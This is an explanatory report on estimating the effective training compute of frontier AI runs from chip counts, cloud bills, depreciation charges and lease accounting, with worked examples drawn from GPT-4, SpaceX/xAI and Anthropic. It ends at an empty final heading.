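# Estimating the effective compute of frontier AI training runs on leased or shared hardware

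## What is being estimated, and why ownership does not settle it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers and governments use it as a rough measure of the size of an AI project, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The developers of the most advanced models, usually called frontier developers, seldom publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from public information, such as a company's spending on computing, the electricity its data centres draw, or the number of chips a supplier has sold.

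Knowing who owns the world's AI chips is not enough to estimate how many operations went into a particular model, because few developers train on chips that they own and use for nothing else. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips owned by their parent companies, which also run advertising systems and other products on them.

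### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which counts as two FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring tools count the pair as one. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed.

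The processors that do this work are called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A chip-hour is one accelerator available to a user for one hour. A developer that rents 1,000 accelerators for a day has 24,000 chip-hours, whether or not it keeps the chips busy.

Since accelerators differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Many training runs, however, use 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and slower to process, and at that precision an H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. Multiplying H100-equivalents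 by the 8-bit speed therefore gives twice the correct figure for a 16-bit run.

No run reaches the hardware's peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and some calculations do not divide neatly among thousands of processors. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run turns into useful operations. An H100 with a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 30% performs about 297 trillion useful operations a second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. It assumes less for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, because much of that time goes into generating answers. The European Commission (2025) assumes 50% in a worked example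 in its guidelines for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act. At half the 16-bit peak, a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s uses 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The last term is the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes experiments, failed attempts and models that are never released. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and 9.6% of that went into final runs. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

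EU law uses a slightly different quantity. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer includes the compute used to generate any private synthetic training data, even samples it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept ten, the compute for all 100 counts. It may leave out exploratory research and safety evaluations. Two people can therefore give different figures for the same model without either making an estimation error.

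### Two meanings of "effective compute"

Much of the research literature uses "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better algorithms or data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, as if its compute budget had grown. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as some baseline would count as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic used the term this way in its 2024 safety policy. A passage quoted in the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* estimates that effective training compute grew roughly 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, with physical compute contributing a factor of 4.2.

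Here, effective compute means the operations that a developer's training run actually receives after deductions for sharing, lost time and incomplete utilisation. Efficiency-adjusted compute also includes the effect of better algorithms. Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100s for 30 days. On paper, they can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision. If half of them serve customers and the other half train a model at 30% utilisation, the run's effective compute is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh of the paper figure.

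Keeping physical compute separate from the efficiency gain preserves the precision of a careful chip count. In Epoch AI's survey, published estimates of the gain range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, so multiplying the chip count by the gain makes the result much less precise.

### Four ways to come by chips

A developer can own its chips, lease them from a cloud company, receive them from a parent company, or pool chips from several owners.

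| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can reassign the chips | Whose accounts list them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | The developer buys them | The developer | The developer's, as property losing value each year |
| Leased from a cloud company | The cloud company buys them; the developer pays rent | The developer, among its own uses and within the contract | Usually the cloud company's; the developer's show the rent |
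| Allocated by a parent | The parent | The parent's management | The parent's, together with chips for every other use |
| Pooled from several owners | Each owner buys its own; the developer pays all of them | The developer, across suppliers, within each contract | Scattered over the owners' accounts; the developer's may show one total for compute |

Before SpaceX acquired it, Elon Musk's company xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, though even then other parties had a stake in some of its data centres. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. The deal did not change how many chips SpaceX owned, but of its roughly 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, only about 1.1 million remained for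 its own laboratory, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

With leased chips, control depends on the contract. Under the May agreements, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are much stricter. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes both companies a minimum payment regardless of use and can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Payment under such a take-or-pay contract is good evidence that a developer reserved capacity, but weaker evidence that it used the chips.

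The company that sends the bill may not own the chips either. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. A developer can also pay for chips that it cannot move to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent computing at Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such chips may change its figures for the two developers by 10–25%.

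When a laboratory uses its parent company's chips, there is no rental contract to read. Alphabet, which owns Google, can shift chips between Google DeepMind, outside cloud customers and its search and advertising business, and it doesn't publish a separate count for the laboratory. The closest figure in its accounts is "Alphabet-level activities", which was $16.76 billion in 2025. Most of that seems to be shared AI research, but it also covers philanthropy and some legal costs, and the research part includes salaries as well as computing.

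Anthropic is the clearest case of pooling. It runs its Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", in the words of the prospectus reported on by Tom's Hardware. Its own software distributes work among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays reporting by Fortune. The prospectus gives no breakdown by type of chip. Google's and Amazon's filings don't supply one either, since they include their contracts with Anthropic, two of the largest, only within a bigger total, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This is probably the hardest of the four arrangements for an outsider to estimate, because the total bill may be known to the nearest hundred million dollars while the hardware behind it has to be guessed.

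### From a bill to a number of operations

Whatever the arrangement, the estimate follows the same chain, which fits in one line:

*C* = *N* × *d* × *r* × *T* × 3,600 × *H* × *U*

*C* is the training compute of the run in FLOP. *N* is the number of chips available in the fleet under study, *d* is the developer's share of that fleet, and *r* is the share of the developer's chips that work on the run. *T* is the length of the run in hours, less any time lost to breakdowns and restarts, and the factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. *H* is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and *U* is utilisation. There are three ways to estimate *N*, and every step of the calculation needs an input that outsiders tend to lack.

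| Link | Calculation | Input most often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money to chips (*N*) | Yearly spending rate ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours) | The price the developer really pays |
| Power to chips (*N*) | Power of the computing equipment ÷ power per installed chip | The mix of chip types |
| Chip counts to chips (*N*) | Chips sold × share already running | The delay between sale and first use |
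| Fleet to developer | × *d* | The parent's internal allocation |
| Developer to run | × *r* | The split between the final run, experiments and customers |
| Chips to chip-hours | × *T* | The dates on which the run began and ended |
| Chip-hours to peak operations | × 3,600 × *H* | The number format used in training |
| Peak to useful operations | × *U* | A measured utilisation |

Suppose a developer has a cloud bill of $4 billion a year and pays $2 per H100e-hour. One H100e costs $17,520 a year, so the bill covers about 228,000 of them. The bill is the developer's own, so *d* is 1. If the final run takes a fifth of the fleet for 90 days, it uses about 45,700 H100e for 2,160 hours, or 98.6 million chip-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak and 30% utilisation, that is roughly 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP.

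Because the formula is a product, errors in its inputs can cancel out. If an estimate halves *r* and doubles *U*, the total is unchanged, so a plausible total is poor evidence that the inputs were right. The middle of the chain needs the most scrutiny. Meta announced in late 2024 that it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models, but Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed the following year, used 32,000. An analyst who equated the cluster with the run would have overstated the number of chips about threefold. Assumptions about run length also become outdated. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020.

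Epoch AI's widely quoted fleet estimates cover only the first part of the chain. They count a chip as "used" when a developer has it available, even if it is sometimes idle, and they combine research, training and serving customers. Estimating the compute for a single model also requires *r*, *T* and *U*.

One method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data rather than from chips. A standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) processed in training. Two of these are for running the token through the model and four are for calculating corrections to the parameters. The Commission applies this method to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This method is better when both numbers are public, but the leading closed developers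 rarely publish either, so the hardware chain is still needed.

### Who needs the answer

Regulators need the estimate because some laws attach duties to a compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold for the EU's most demanding duties is 10^25 FLOP, and a developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross it. A regulator can tolerate more error when a model is far from the threshold. The estimate for the invented run above could be five times too high, and the run would still be over. For a model near the threshold, even an error within the 30% margin that the Commission allows in developers' own estimates could change which side the model is placed on.

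Researchers who track progress can tolerate more error. According to Epoch AI, the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misplaces a model by about five months. That error is acceptable on a chart that covers six years, but too large for determining which of two rival laboratories has the larger run.

Investors mostly want estimates of the earlier links in the chain, in dollars, and they can tolerate little error. Epoch AI advises against using its ownership figures for financial analysis. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion. A 30% error would satisfy most people who count FLOP, but in an outside estimate of that spending it would amount to $2.7 billion, about a sixth of the company's revenue.

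## Splitting an owner's cost into depreciation, power and overheads

To convert spending into chip-hours, an analyst needs a cost per chip-hour. A developer that rents can find this on its invoice. An owner buys its hardware once and uses it for years, so its hourly cost includes a share of the purchase price, called depreciation. Depreciation is by far the largest part of the hourly cost, and it depends on a judgement about how long the hardware will stay useful. Electricity, buildings, staff and interest make up the rest.

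### A cost model from the GPT-4 era

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applies a detailed version of this split to 41 models, all released before 2024 and each among the ten largest by training compute at the time. Its prices are out of date, but the steps still work for newer hardware.

The model begins with the price of a bare chip and works up to the price of the same chip running in a cluster:

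purchase cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The first factor covers the rest of the server (CPUs, memory and the links between its chips) and the seller's markup. Cottier and colleagues calculated it by dividing the price of a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, by the price of eight GPUs bought singly. The ratio was 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100, three successive Nvidia chips, and they used an average of 1.64 for the others. The second factor covers the network between servers. In Nvidia's reference design for an H100 cluster, the network accounts for about 19% of the total cost and the servers for the other 81%, so the factor is 100/81, or 1.23.

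The combined factor is about 2.02, so a chip that sells for $20,000 costs a little over $40,000 by the time it is ready for a large training run. Someone who knows the price of the whole server can divide it by eight and apply only the network factor.

Next comes the loss of value. New GPUs had been offering about 1.38 times as much computing per dollar each year, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Cottier and colleagues assumed that the value of an old chip falls at the same pace, since a buyer has little reason to pay more for old computing than for new. A chip then keeps 72% of its value after one year, 52% after two and 38% after three. The hardware cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while the run is using them:

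value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

hardware cost of run ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss when the run begins, calculated as 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. The loss over a full year is 28% rather than 32%, because each month's fall starts from a lower value. The difference hardly matters for a run of a few months.

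The formula leaves out physical wear. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model, saw one or two failures a week in a cluster of 384 A100s. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years at two failures a week, and Nvidia's warranty covers defects. The result is fairly insensitive to the rate of decline. At 0.10 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.14, costs fall by 15% on average, and at 0.18 they rise by 10%. With a faster decline, the run uses up a larger fraction of the hardware's value, but the hardware is worth less when the run starts.

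The last term is electricity:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power × average load × PUE × chip-hours

Rated power is the most that a chip and its share of the server should draw, in kilowatts. Cottier and colleagues assumed that during training, GPUs draw an average of 75% of their rated power and Google's TPUs draw 43%. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment, so it accounts for the electricity used for cooling and distribution. Cottier and colleagues used a PUE of 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for everyone else.

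On average, the chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. Only the energy share varied much with the model and its hardware. The other three shares follow almost directly from the assumed factors of 1.64 and 1.23, so they reflect those assumptions more than the costs of any particular cluster.

### Why GPT-4 cost both $800 million and $40 million

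Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. They put the cost of the training run at $40 million, which covers electricity and the run's share of the hardware cost (the amortised cost).

A rough reconstruction shows where the factor of 20 comes from. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Suppose the run took 90 days on A100s, which came out in May 2020 and, under the cost model's rule, reached buyers about 90 days later. The hardware would have been about 1.75 years old when the run began, and its value would have fallen to 57% of the purchase price, or $455 million. At a yearly depreciation rate of 0.32, the 90-day run would have used up about 8% of that remaining value, or $36 million. Electricity accounts for most of the rest of the run's cost.

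The cluster had therefore lost about $345 million of its value before the run began, and it was still worth more than $400 million when the run ended. The $800 million is the right figure for the cost of entering the field, because a developer must own the cluster before it can rent out the other nine months of the year. The $40 million is better for comparing one run with another. Dividing either figure by the wrong price gives the wrong number of chips. For example, dividing the $40 million by the purchase price of a chip would give a twentieth of the chips that OpenAI used.

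### What a current system costs

The cost model covers only the cluster. It leaves out the building with its power and cooling equipment, the people who run it, and the interest on money borrowed to buy the hardware. It also leaves out researchers' pay and equity, which Cottier and colleagues estimated separately for four AI models at 29–49% of total development cost.

More recent estimates cover the whole data centre, which shows how large some of these omissions are. The broker Bernstein put the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack, at $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. For Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after GB200,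 the server manufacturer Foxconn estimates $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That would include up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion for the racks.

| Estimate | Up-front cost per gigawatt | Computing hardware | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, GB200 | $35 billion | 58% | 42% |
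| Epoch AI, typical frontier data centre | $44 billion | 68% | 32% |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $47 billion | 69% | 31% |

The totals are not strictly comparable, since a gigawatt can mean the power of the servers alone or of the whole site. Nvidia's own figure was higher still, at $50–60 billion, which Bernstein attributed to Nvidia having future generations of hardware in mind. The split varies too, but in all three estimates 31–42% of the money goes to items that Cottier and colleagues did not count.

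Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates, as of May 2026, that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers accounting for 60% of the total cost of ownership. Epoch AI calculated how many GB200 racks a gigawatt could power and took server and networking prices from public estimates by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Foxconn puts electricity alone at $1.3 billion a year, more than Epoch AI's entire operating cost. That is almost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site drawing a full gigawatt around the clock, so Foxconn probably assumed expensive power or a larger total draw.

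Foxconn also put yearly depreciation at $7.8 billion, six times the power bill. That equals the entire $47 billion spread over six years, but it is also close to the cost of the racks alone spread over four years. An outsider can do little with a depreciation figure until the owner states which assets it covers and over how many years.

### One chip, several hourly costs

At Bernstein's prices, the computing hardware in a GB200 rack costs about $47,000 per GPU. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network.

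Company accounts normally use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the chip's cost evenly over a set number of years, called its useful life. Depreciation comes to $0.76 for every hour of the year if the useful life is six years, $1.14 if it is four, and $1.52 if it is three.

The Cottier model follows market value instead, so its hourly charge is highest when the chip is new. Its formula for short runs gives $1.47 an hour for a run that starts on the day the chip becomes available. The average over the first year is $1.26 an hour, and the rate keeps falling after that.

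| | Straight-line, six years | Straight-line, four years | Straight-line, three years | Market value, falling 28% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour, first year | $0.76 | $1.14 | $1.52 | $1.26 |
| Cost per hour, third year | $0.76 | $1.14 | $1.52 | $0.66 |
| Cost per hour, fifth year | $0.76 | $0 | $0 | $0.35 |
| Value left after three years | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $15,200 |

The depreciation methods differ most for new chips, which frontier developers tend to use for training. A run in the first weeks of a chip's life costs almost twice as much when depreciation is based on market value as in accounts that assume a six-year life. The run performs the same operations under either method, so comparing two developers' training costs is of little use unless both figures use the same one.

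Electricity is a minor cost by comparison. If the chip and its share of the server are rated at 1.4 kilowatts and run at 75% of that, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the cost is about 10 cents an hour (9 cents at a PUE of 1.1 and 10.5 cents at 1.25). Doubling the electricity price adds another 10 cents, while halving the useful life from six years to three adds 76 cents.

Buildings add only about as much to the hourly cost as power does, even though they take a third of the initial investment, because they last longer than the computing hardware. Under Epoch AI's split of that investment, $40,000 of computing hardware needs about $18,700 of other construction. Spread over 20 years, that comes to $0.11 an hour.

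Interest can cost much more. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus reports that xAI issued $3 billion of notes at 12.5% in June 2025. At that rate, borrowing the full $40,000 costs $5,000 in the first year, or $0.57 an hour. After acquiring xAI, SpaceX repaid the notes in March 2026 with part of a bridge loan that had an effective rate of 4.58%, which would reduce the interest to $0.21 an hour. Two owners of identical chips can therefore have costs that differ by $0.36 an hour because of their borrowing rates alone.

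### From a depreciation charge back to chips

Analysts can also work backwards from a company's depreciation to the number of chips it owns. If a company reports $1 billion of yearly depreciation on chips that cost $40,000 each, and spreads the cost over six years, each chip accounts for $6,667 a year and the company has 150,000 of them. With a four-year schedule it would have 100,000 chips, and with a three-year schedule 75,000.

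The price per chip has to cover the same equipment as the depreciation charge. Accounts usually combine servers and networking, so the right divisor is the price of the chip in its cluster. If $40,000 were the price of the bare chip, the Cottier factors would raise the full cost to about $80,700, and the estimate would fall from 150,000 chips to about 74,000. Using the wrong price causes as large an error as mistaking a three-year life for a six-year one.

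Timing causes a further error. A company that buys hardware steadily through the year charges, on average, only half a year's depreciation on the new purchases. The annual charge therefore corresponds to the number of chips at around mid-year, and a fast-growing fleet may be far larger by year-end. The calculation also misses chips that are still running after they have fully depreciated, but this matters less for now because so much of the AI hardware in use is recent.

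A change in accounting policy can be mistaken for a change in the number of chips. When an owner shortens the useful life of new servers from six years to five, the yearly depreciation on them rises by 20%. An analyst who estimated the number of new chips from depreciation and missed the change would overcount them by 20%.

### How long does a chip last?

Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta depreciate their GPUs and related hardware over roughly five or six years. Many large technology companies had lengthened their schedules between 2020 and 2024. In 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its estimate again, according to the National Law Review.

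The investor Michael Burry argues that these schedules are too long. He puts the economic life of a GPU at two to three years because Nvidia releases new chips so quickly. On that basis, the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation, and so overstate their profits, by about $176 billion in total from 2026 to 2028.

The sceptical analysis that Fortune reports defines the end of a machine's economic life as the point when its revenue no longer covers depreciation, operating expenses and the cost of capital. It concludes that AI hardware reaches this point much sooner than the accounts assume, and Fortune's headline puts it at three years. This is a sensible way to judge whether the purchase was a good investment, but a poor guide to whether the chip is still in use. The owner has already spent the purchase money, so it gains by running the chip as long as the revenue exceeds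 the cost of power and upkeep, unless a newer chip could make better use of the same space and electricity.

Nvidia replies that its customers chose depreciation periods of four to six years because that is how long they have seen the hardware last and stay in use. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, cites five-year customer contracts and resale values of 95% for older chips such as the A100 and H100 (Duprey, 2026, *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*). SiliconANGLE says owners can move ageing GPUs from training to serving customers and then to internal work. It estimates that this extends their useful lives two to three times and calls six years an emerging standard, though it doubts that GPUs will last as long as ordinary servers did before generative AI.

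Everyone quoted here has money at stake or a case to make. Burry had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, Nvidia sells the chips, and CoreWeave's profits depend on its depreciation schedule. The resale figure and the rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a chip life of two or three years, but both come from a period of shortage. They are good evidence that older chips have kept their value so far, but weaker evidence about what a chip bought in 2026 will be worth in 2031, after several more generations of chips and perhaps a glut.

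Much of this dispute does not matter for counting chips. The reported depreciation charge is the purchase cost divided by the number of years the owner chose, so multiplying the charge by that same number recovers the purchase cost, even if the number is unrealistic. Applying Burry's three years to accounts that use six would wrongly halve the estimated number of chips. The economic life matters when estimating what a training run actually cost the owner.

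### SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI and the social network X, reported $3.57 billion of depreciation and amortisation in 2025, up from $1.68 billion in 2024. SpaceX's *S-1/A* lists the useful lives of its property and equipment among the estimates that require significant judgement. If we treat the servers' useful life as unknown and assume $40,000 per chip, the 2025 charge could represent 268,000 chips depreciated over three years, 357,000 over four or 535,000 over six.

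The balance sheet offers a better way to estimate the number of chips, without assuming a useful life. SpaceX valued its servers and networking equipment at $6.9 billion at the end of 2024 and $22.7 billion a year later, apparently at original cost before depreciation. Dividing the later figure by $40,000 per chip gives about 567,000 chips. This assumes that all the equipment is AI hardware, although some must serve X and the satellite business. SpaceX reported 0.8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, so the equipment cost about $28 billion per gigawatt. That is close to Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion, which makes the total at least plausible for the size of the site.

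Comparing the two accounts also gives a rough estimate of the useful life. The opening and closing balances average $14.8 billion, which implies a life of 4.1 years if the segment's whole charge came from servers and networking. But the charge also covers other assets. SpaceX's intangible assets, such as acquired brands and customer relationships, shrank by $663 million during the year, and it recorded $330 million of amortisation on leased equipment. If both amounts belong to the AI segment, removing them raises the implied life to 5.7 years. That is in line with the rest of the industry, although the true figure would be lower if most of the servers arrived late in the year.

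When a fleet grows this fast, the annual charge understates its current size. The AI segment charged $1.49 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $6 billion. An analyst who used the 2025 total to size the fleet in early 2026 would miss about 40% of it. Cash spending also lags the fleet's growth. The segment's capital expenditure in 2025 was $12.7 billion, but its server and networking balance rose by $15.8 billion. Part of the difference is probably equipment that SpaceX had received but not yet paid for. Across the whole company, such unpaid bills grew from $2.5 billion to $7.1 billion.

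### Google's TPUs

For many years, Google's TPUs had no purchase price from which the method could start. Google designed them for its own data centres and rented some out through its cloud service, but did not sell them.

Cottier and colleagues estimated the price of Google's TPUs in two ways. For the low estimate, they started with the cost of manufacturing an H100 and its share of the server and network, which they put at $8,665. They scaled this down to each TPU's speed and adjusted for the year, because computing was more expensive when the older TPUs came out. For the TPU v4 of 2021, which has 28% of the H100's speed, this gave $3,570, or about $2,200 for the chip alone. The estimate leaves out Google's design costs, its smaller production volumes and the expense of working with Broadcom, which helps develop the chips.

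The high figure is what Google might have charged if it had been in Nvidia's position. Cottier and colleagues adjusted the prices of Nvidia GPUs with similar specifications for speed and date, which gave $12,119 for the TPU v4. This price includes Nvidia's profit margin, which Google does not pay on its own chips. They used the geometric mean of the low and high figures (the square root of their product), which is about $5,200.

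The low and high prices differ by a factor of 5.5, and so do the chip counts derived from them. With the server and network factors added, $1 billion of yearly depreciation over six years could represent 1.35 million TPU v4s at the low price or 245,000 at the high one. This uncertainty affects trends too. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4-fold a year across all the models, but 2.9-fold when they left out those trained on TPUs.

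The manufacturing estimate is also out of date. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged next to the processor, rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate. Because the price of memory now affects a chip's cost more than the price of the processor, scaling the old H100 figure by processing speed alone would probably give the wrong cost for a current TPU.

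## Reading lease payments and cloud contracts in company accounts

An analyst can estimate the number of chips from depreciation only by using the accounts of the company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so their accounts show what they paid to use it. That price combines the owner's costs and profit in a single figure. To estimate the number of chips from it, an analyst has to know what the contract covers and where the tenant's accountants recorded the payments.

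### What the rent pays for

If the owner of a $40,000 chip rents it out at $2 an hour and spreads the purchase cost over six years, $0.76 of each hour's rent covers depreciation, about $0.10 covers electricity and $0.11 covers the building. Interest takes another $0.21 to $0.57, based on the two borrowing rates in SpaceX's accounts. That leaves $0.46 to $0.82 for staff, repairs, hours when nobody rents the chip, and profit.

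The tenant seldom sees this breakdown and doesn't need it. An analyst doesn't need it either, as long as the price per chip-hour covers the same costs as the bill. Dividing a rent bill by the owner's $0.76 of depreciation instead of the $2 rent would overstate chip-hours by a factor of 2.6.

Contracts also differ in what they include. A cloud contract usually covers everything from the chips to the cooling. An equipment lease covers the machines, and the lessee pays someone else to house and power them. A data-centre lease covers a building and its power supply, and the lessee gets the chips elsewhere.

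Anthropic has signed all three kinds of contract. It rents running GPUs from SpaceX and leases TPU systems through Broadcom. In July 2026, the data-centre company TeraWulf reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, according to capefearadvisors. UA.News reports that Anthropic calls its plan to lease hardware and have partners supply the sites, power and operations "Anthropic Direct". As more of its spending moves to such arrangements, a single average price will describe that spending less accurately, because a dollar of equipment rent pays for more chips than a dollar of cloud services, and building rent pays for none.

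### When a contract counts as a lease

The US accounting standard for leases (ASC 842) and the international one (IFRS 16) use nearly the same test. A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment.

An identified asset is a particular machine or set of machines. The contract can list the racks, or it can identify them indirectly if the supplier has only one suitable cluster. If the supplier can swap in other machines throughout the contract, and would gain by doing so, the customer has no identified asset. A share of a machine's capacity doesn't normally count as an identified asset unless it is physically separate or amounts to nearly the whole machine.

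To control the asset, the customer must get substantially all of the economic benefits from using it during the contract, so others can make little use of it. The customer must also have the right to direct its use, which means deciding how and for what purpose it runs. A developer that chooses which model to train on a cluster, and when, meets this second condition even if the supplier's staff do all the maintenance.

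Capacity from a cloud company's general pool normally doesn't count as a lease, because the supplier picks the machines and can move the customer's work between them. A dedicated cluster may count as one, whatever the contract is called. In the prospectus passage that Willison quotes, SpaceX calls its May 2026 contracts with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements", but they give Anthropic all of Colossus 1. If Anthropic decides what runs there and SpaceX cannot freely substitute other hardware, part of the arrangement could count as a lease.

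Even a contract that counts as a lease might never appear on the balance sheet. Both standards let lessees leave out leases of 12 months or less, and they count only the period for which the contract is enforceable. If either side can end the contract without the other's consent and without a significant penalty, that period may last only as long as the notice period. A contract that both sides expect to last until 2029 could therefore count as a lease of a few months.

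US companies classify their remaining leases as finance leases or operating leases. A finance lease resembles a purchase. For example, it may last for most of the hardware's remaining life (many companies draw the line at 75%), or its payments, discounted to present value, may come to nearly all of the hardware's price (often 90%). Any other lease is an operating lease. Under IFRS 16, lessees treat almost every lease much as a US company treats a finance lease.

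### One contract in three sets of accounts

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 of the $40,000 chips for three years at $2 per chip-hour, or about $175 million a year. $125 million of this pays for the hardware and $50 million for power, space and staff. The developer can borrow at 8%.

If the supplier provides the chips from a pool and can swap them, the contract is for a service. The developer records a $175 million expense each year and puts nothing on its balance sheet at the start.

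If the contract specifies the racks, it is an operating lease under US rules, because the three hardware payments have a present value of $322 million, or 81% of the $400 million purchase price, and the three-year term is half of the hardware's six-year life. The developer records $125 million a year as lease cost and $50 million as services. Its balance sheet also shows a "right-of-use" asset of $322 million and a debt of the same size.

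A developer that reports under IFRS 16 records the same asset and debt but a different expense. It depreciates the $322 million evenly over three years, at $107 million a year, and adds interest on what it still owes. The interest falls from $26 million in the first year to $9 million in the third.

| | Cloud service | Operating lease (US) | Finance lease (US) or lease under IFRS 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
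| Service fees, first year | $175 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Operating lease cost, first year | $0 | $125 million | $0 |
| Depreciation, first year | $0 | $0 | $107 million |
| Interest, first year | $0 | $0 | $26 million |
| Total, first year | $175 million | $175 million | $183 million |
| Total over three years | $525 million | $525 million | $525 million |
| Asset on the balance sheet at the start | $0 | $322 million | $322 million |
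| Chips | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

An analyst who looks only at service fees would find 10,000 chips in the first set of accounts and about 2,900 in the other two. Using depreciation can lead to an overcount. Dividing the tenant's $107 million by an owner's depreciation of $6,667 a year per chip over six years gives 16,100 chips. This figure is too high because the tenant is writing off three years of use, and at a faster rate than the owner writes off the chip.

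Adding the four expense lines gives the right answer in the first two cases and is only about 5% too high in the third. The total should exclude the right-of-use asset, because treating the $322 million as a purchase of chips would add 8,000 chips that the rent already covers. It should also exclude the supplier's depreciation on the same hardware, because including it would count all 10,000 chips twice.

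Some tenants treat services as part of the lease, which both standards allow. Their lease cost then includes power and staff, which makes the split harder to see. Payments that vary with use, such as metered electricity, generally stay out of the lease debt.

This will probably matter more for Anthropic as its Broadcom leases begin. They run for five years, about 83% of a six-year useful life, so they may well count as finance leases. Companies normally report interest on finance leases separately from operating expenses, and on a five-year lease at 8%, interest makes up about a fifth of the payments. An estimate based on Anthropic's operating expense for computing would then leave out that part of the cost of the newest chips.

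### Minimum payments and the right to leave

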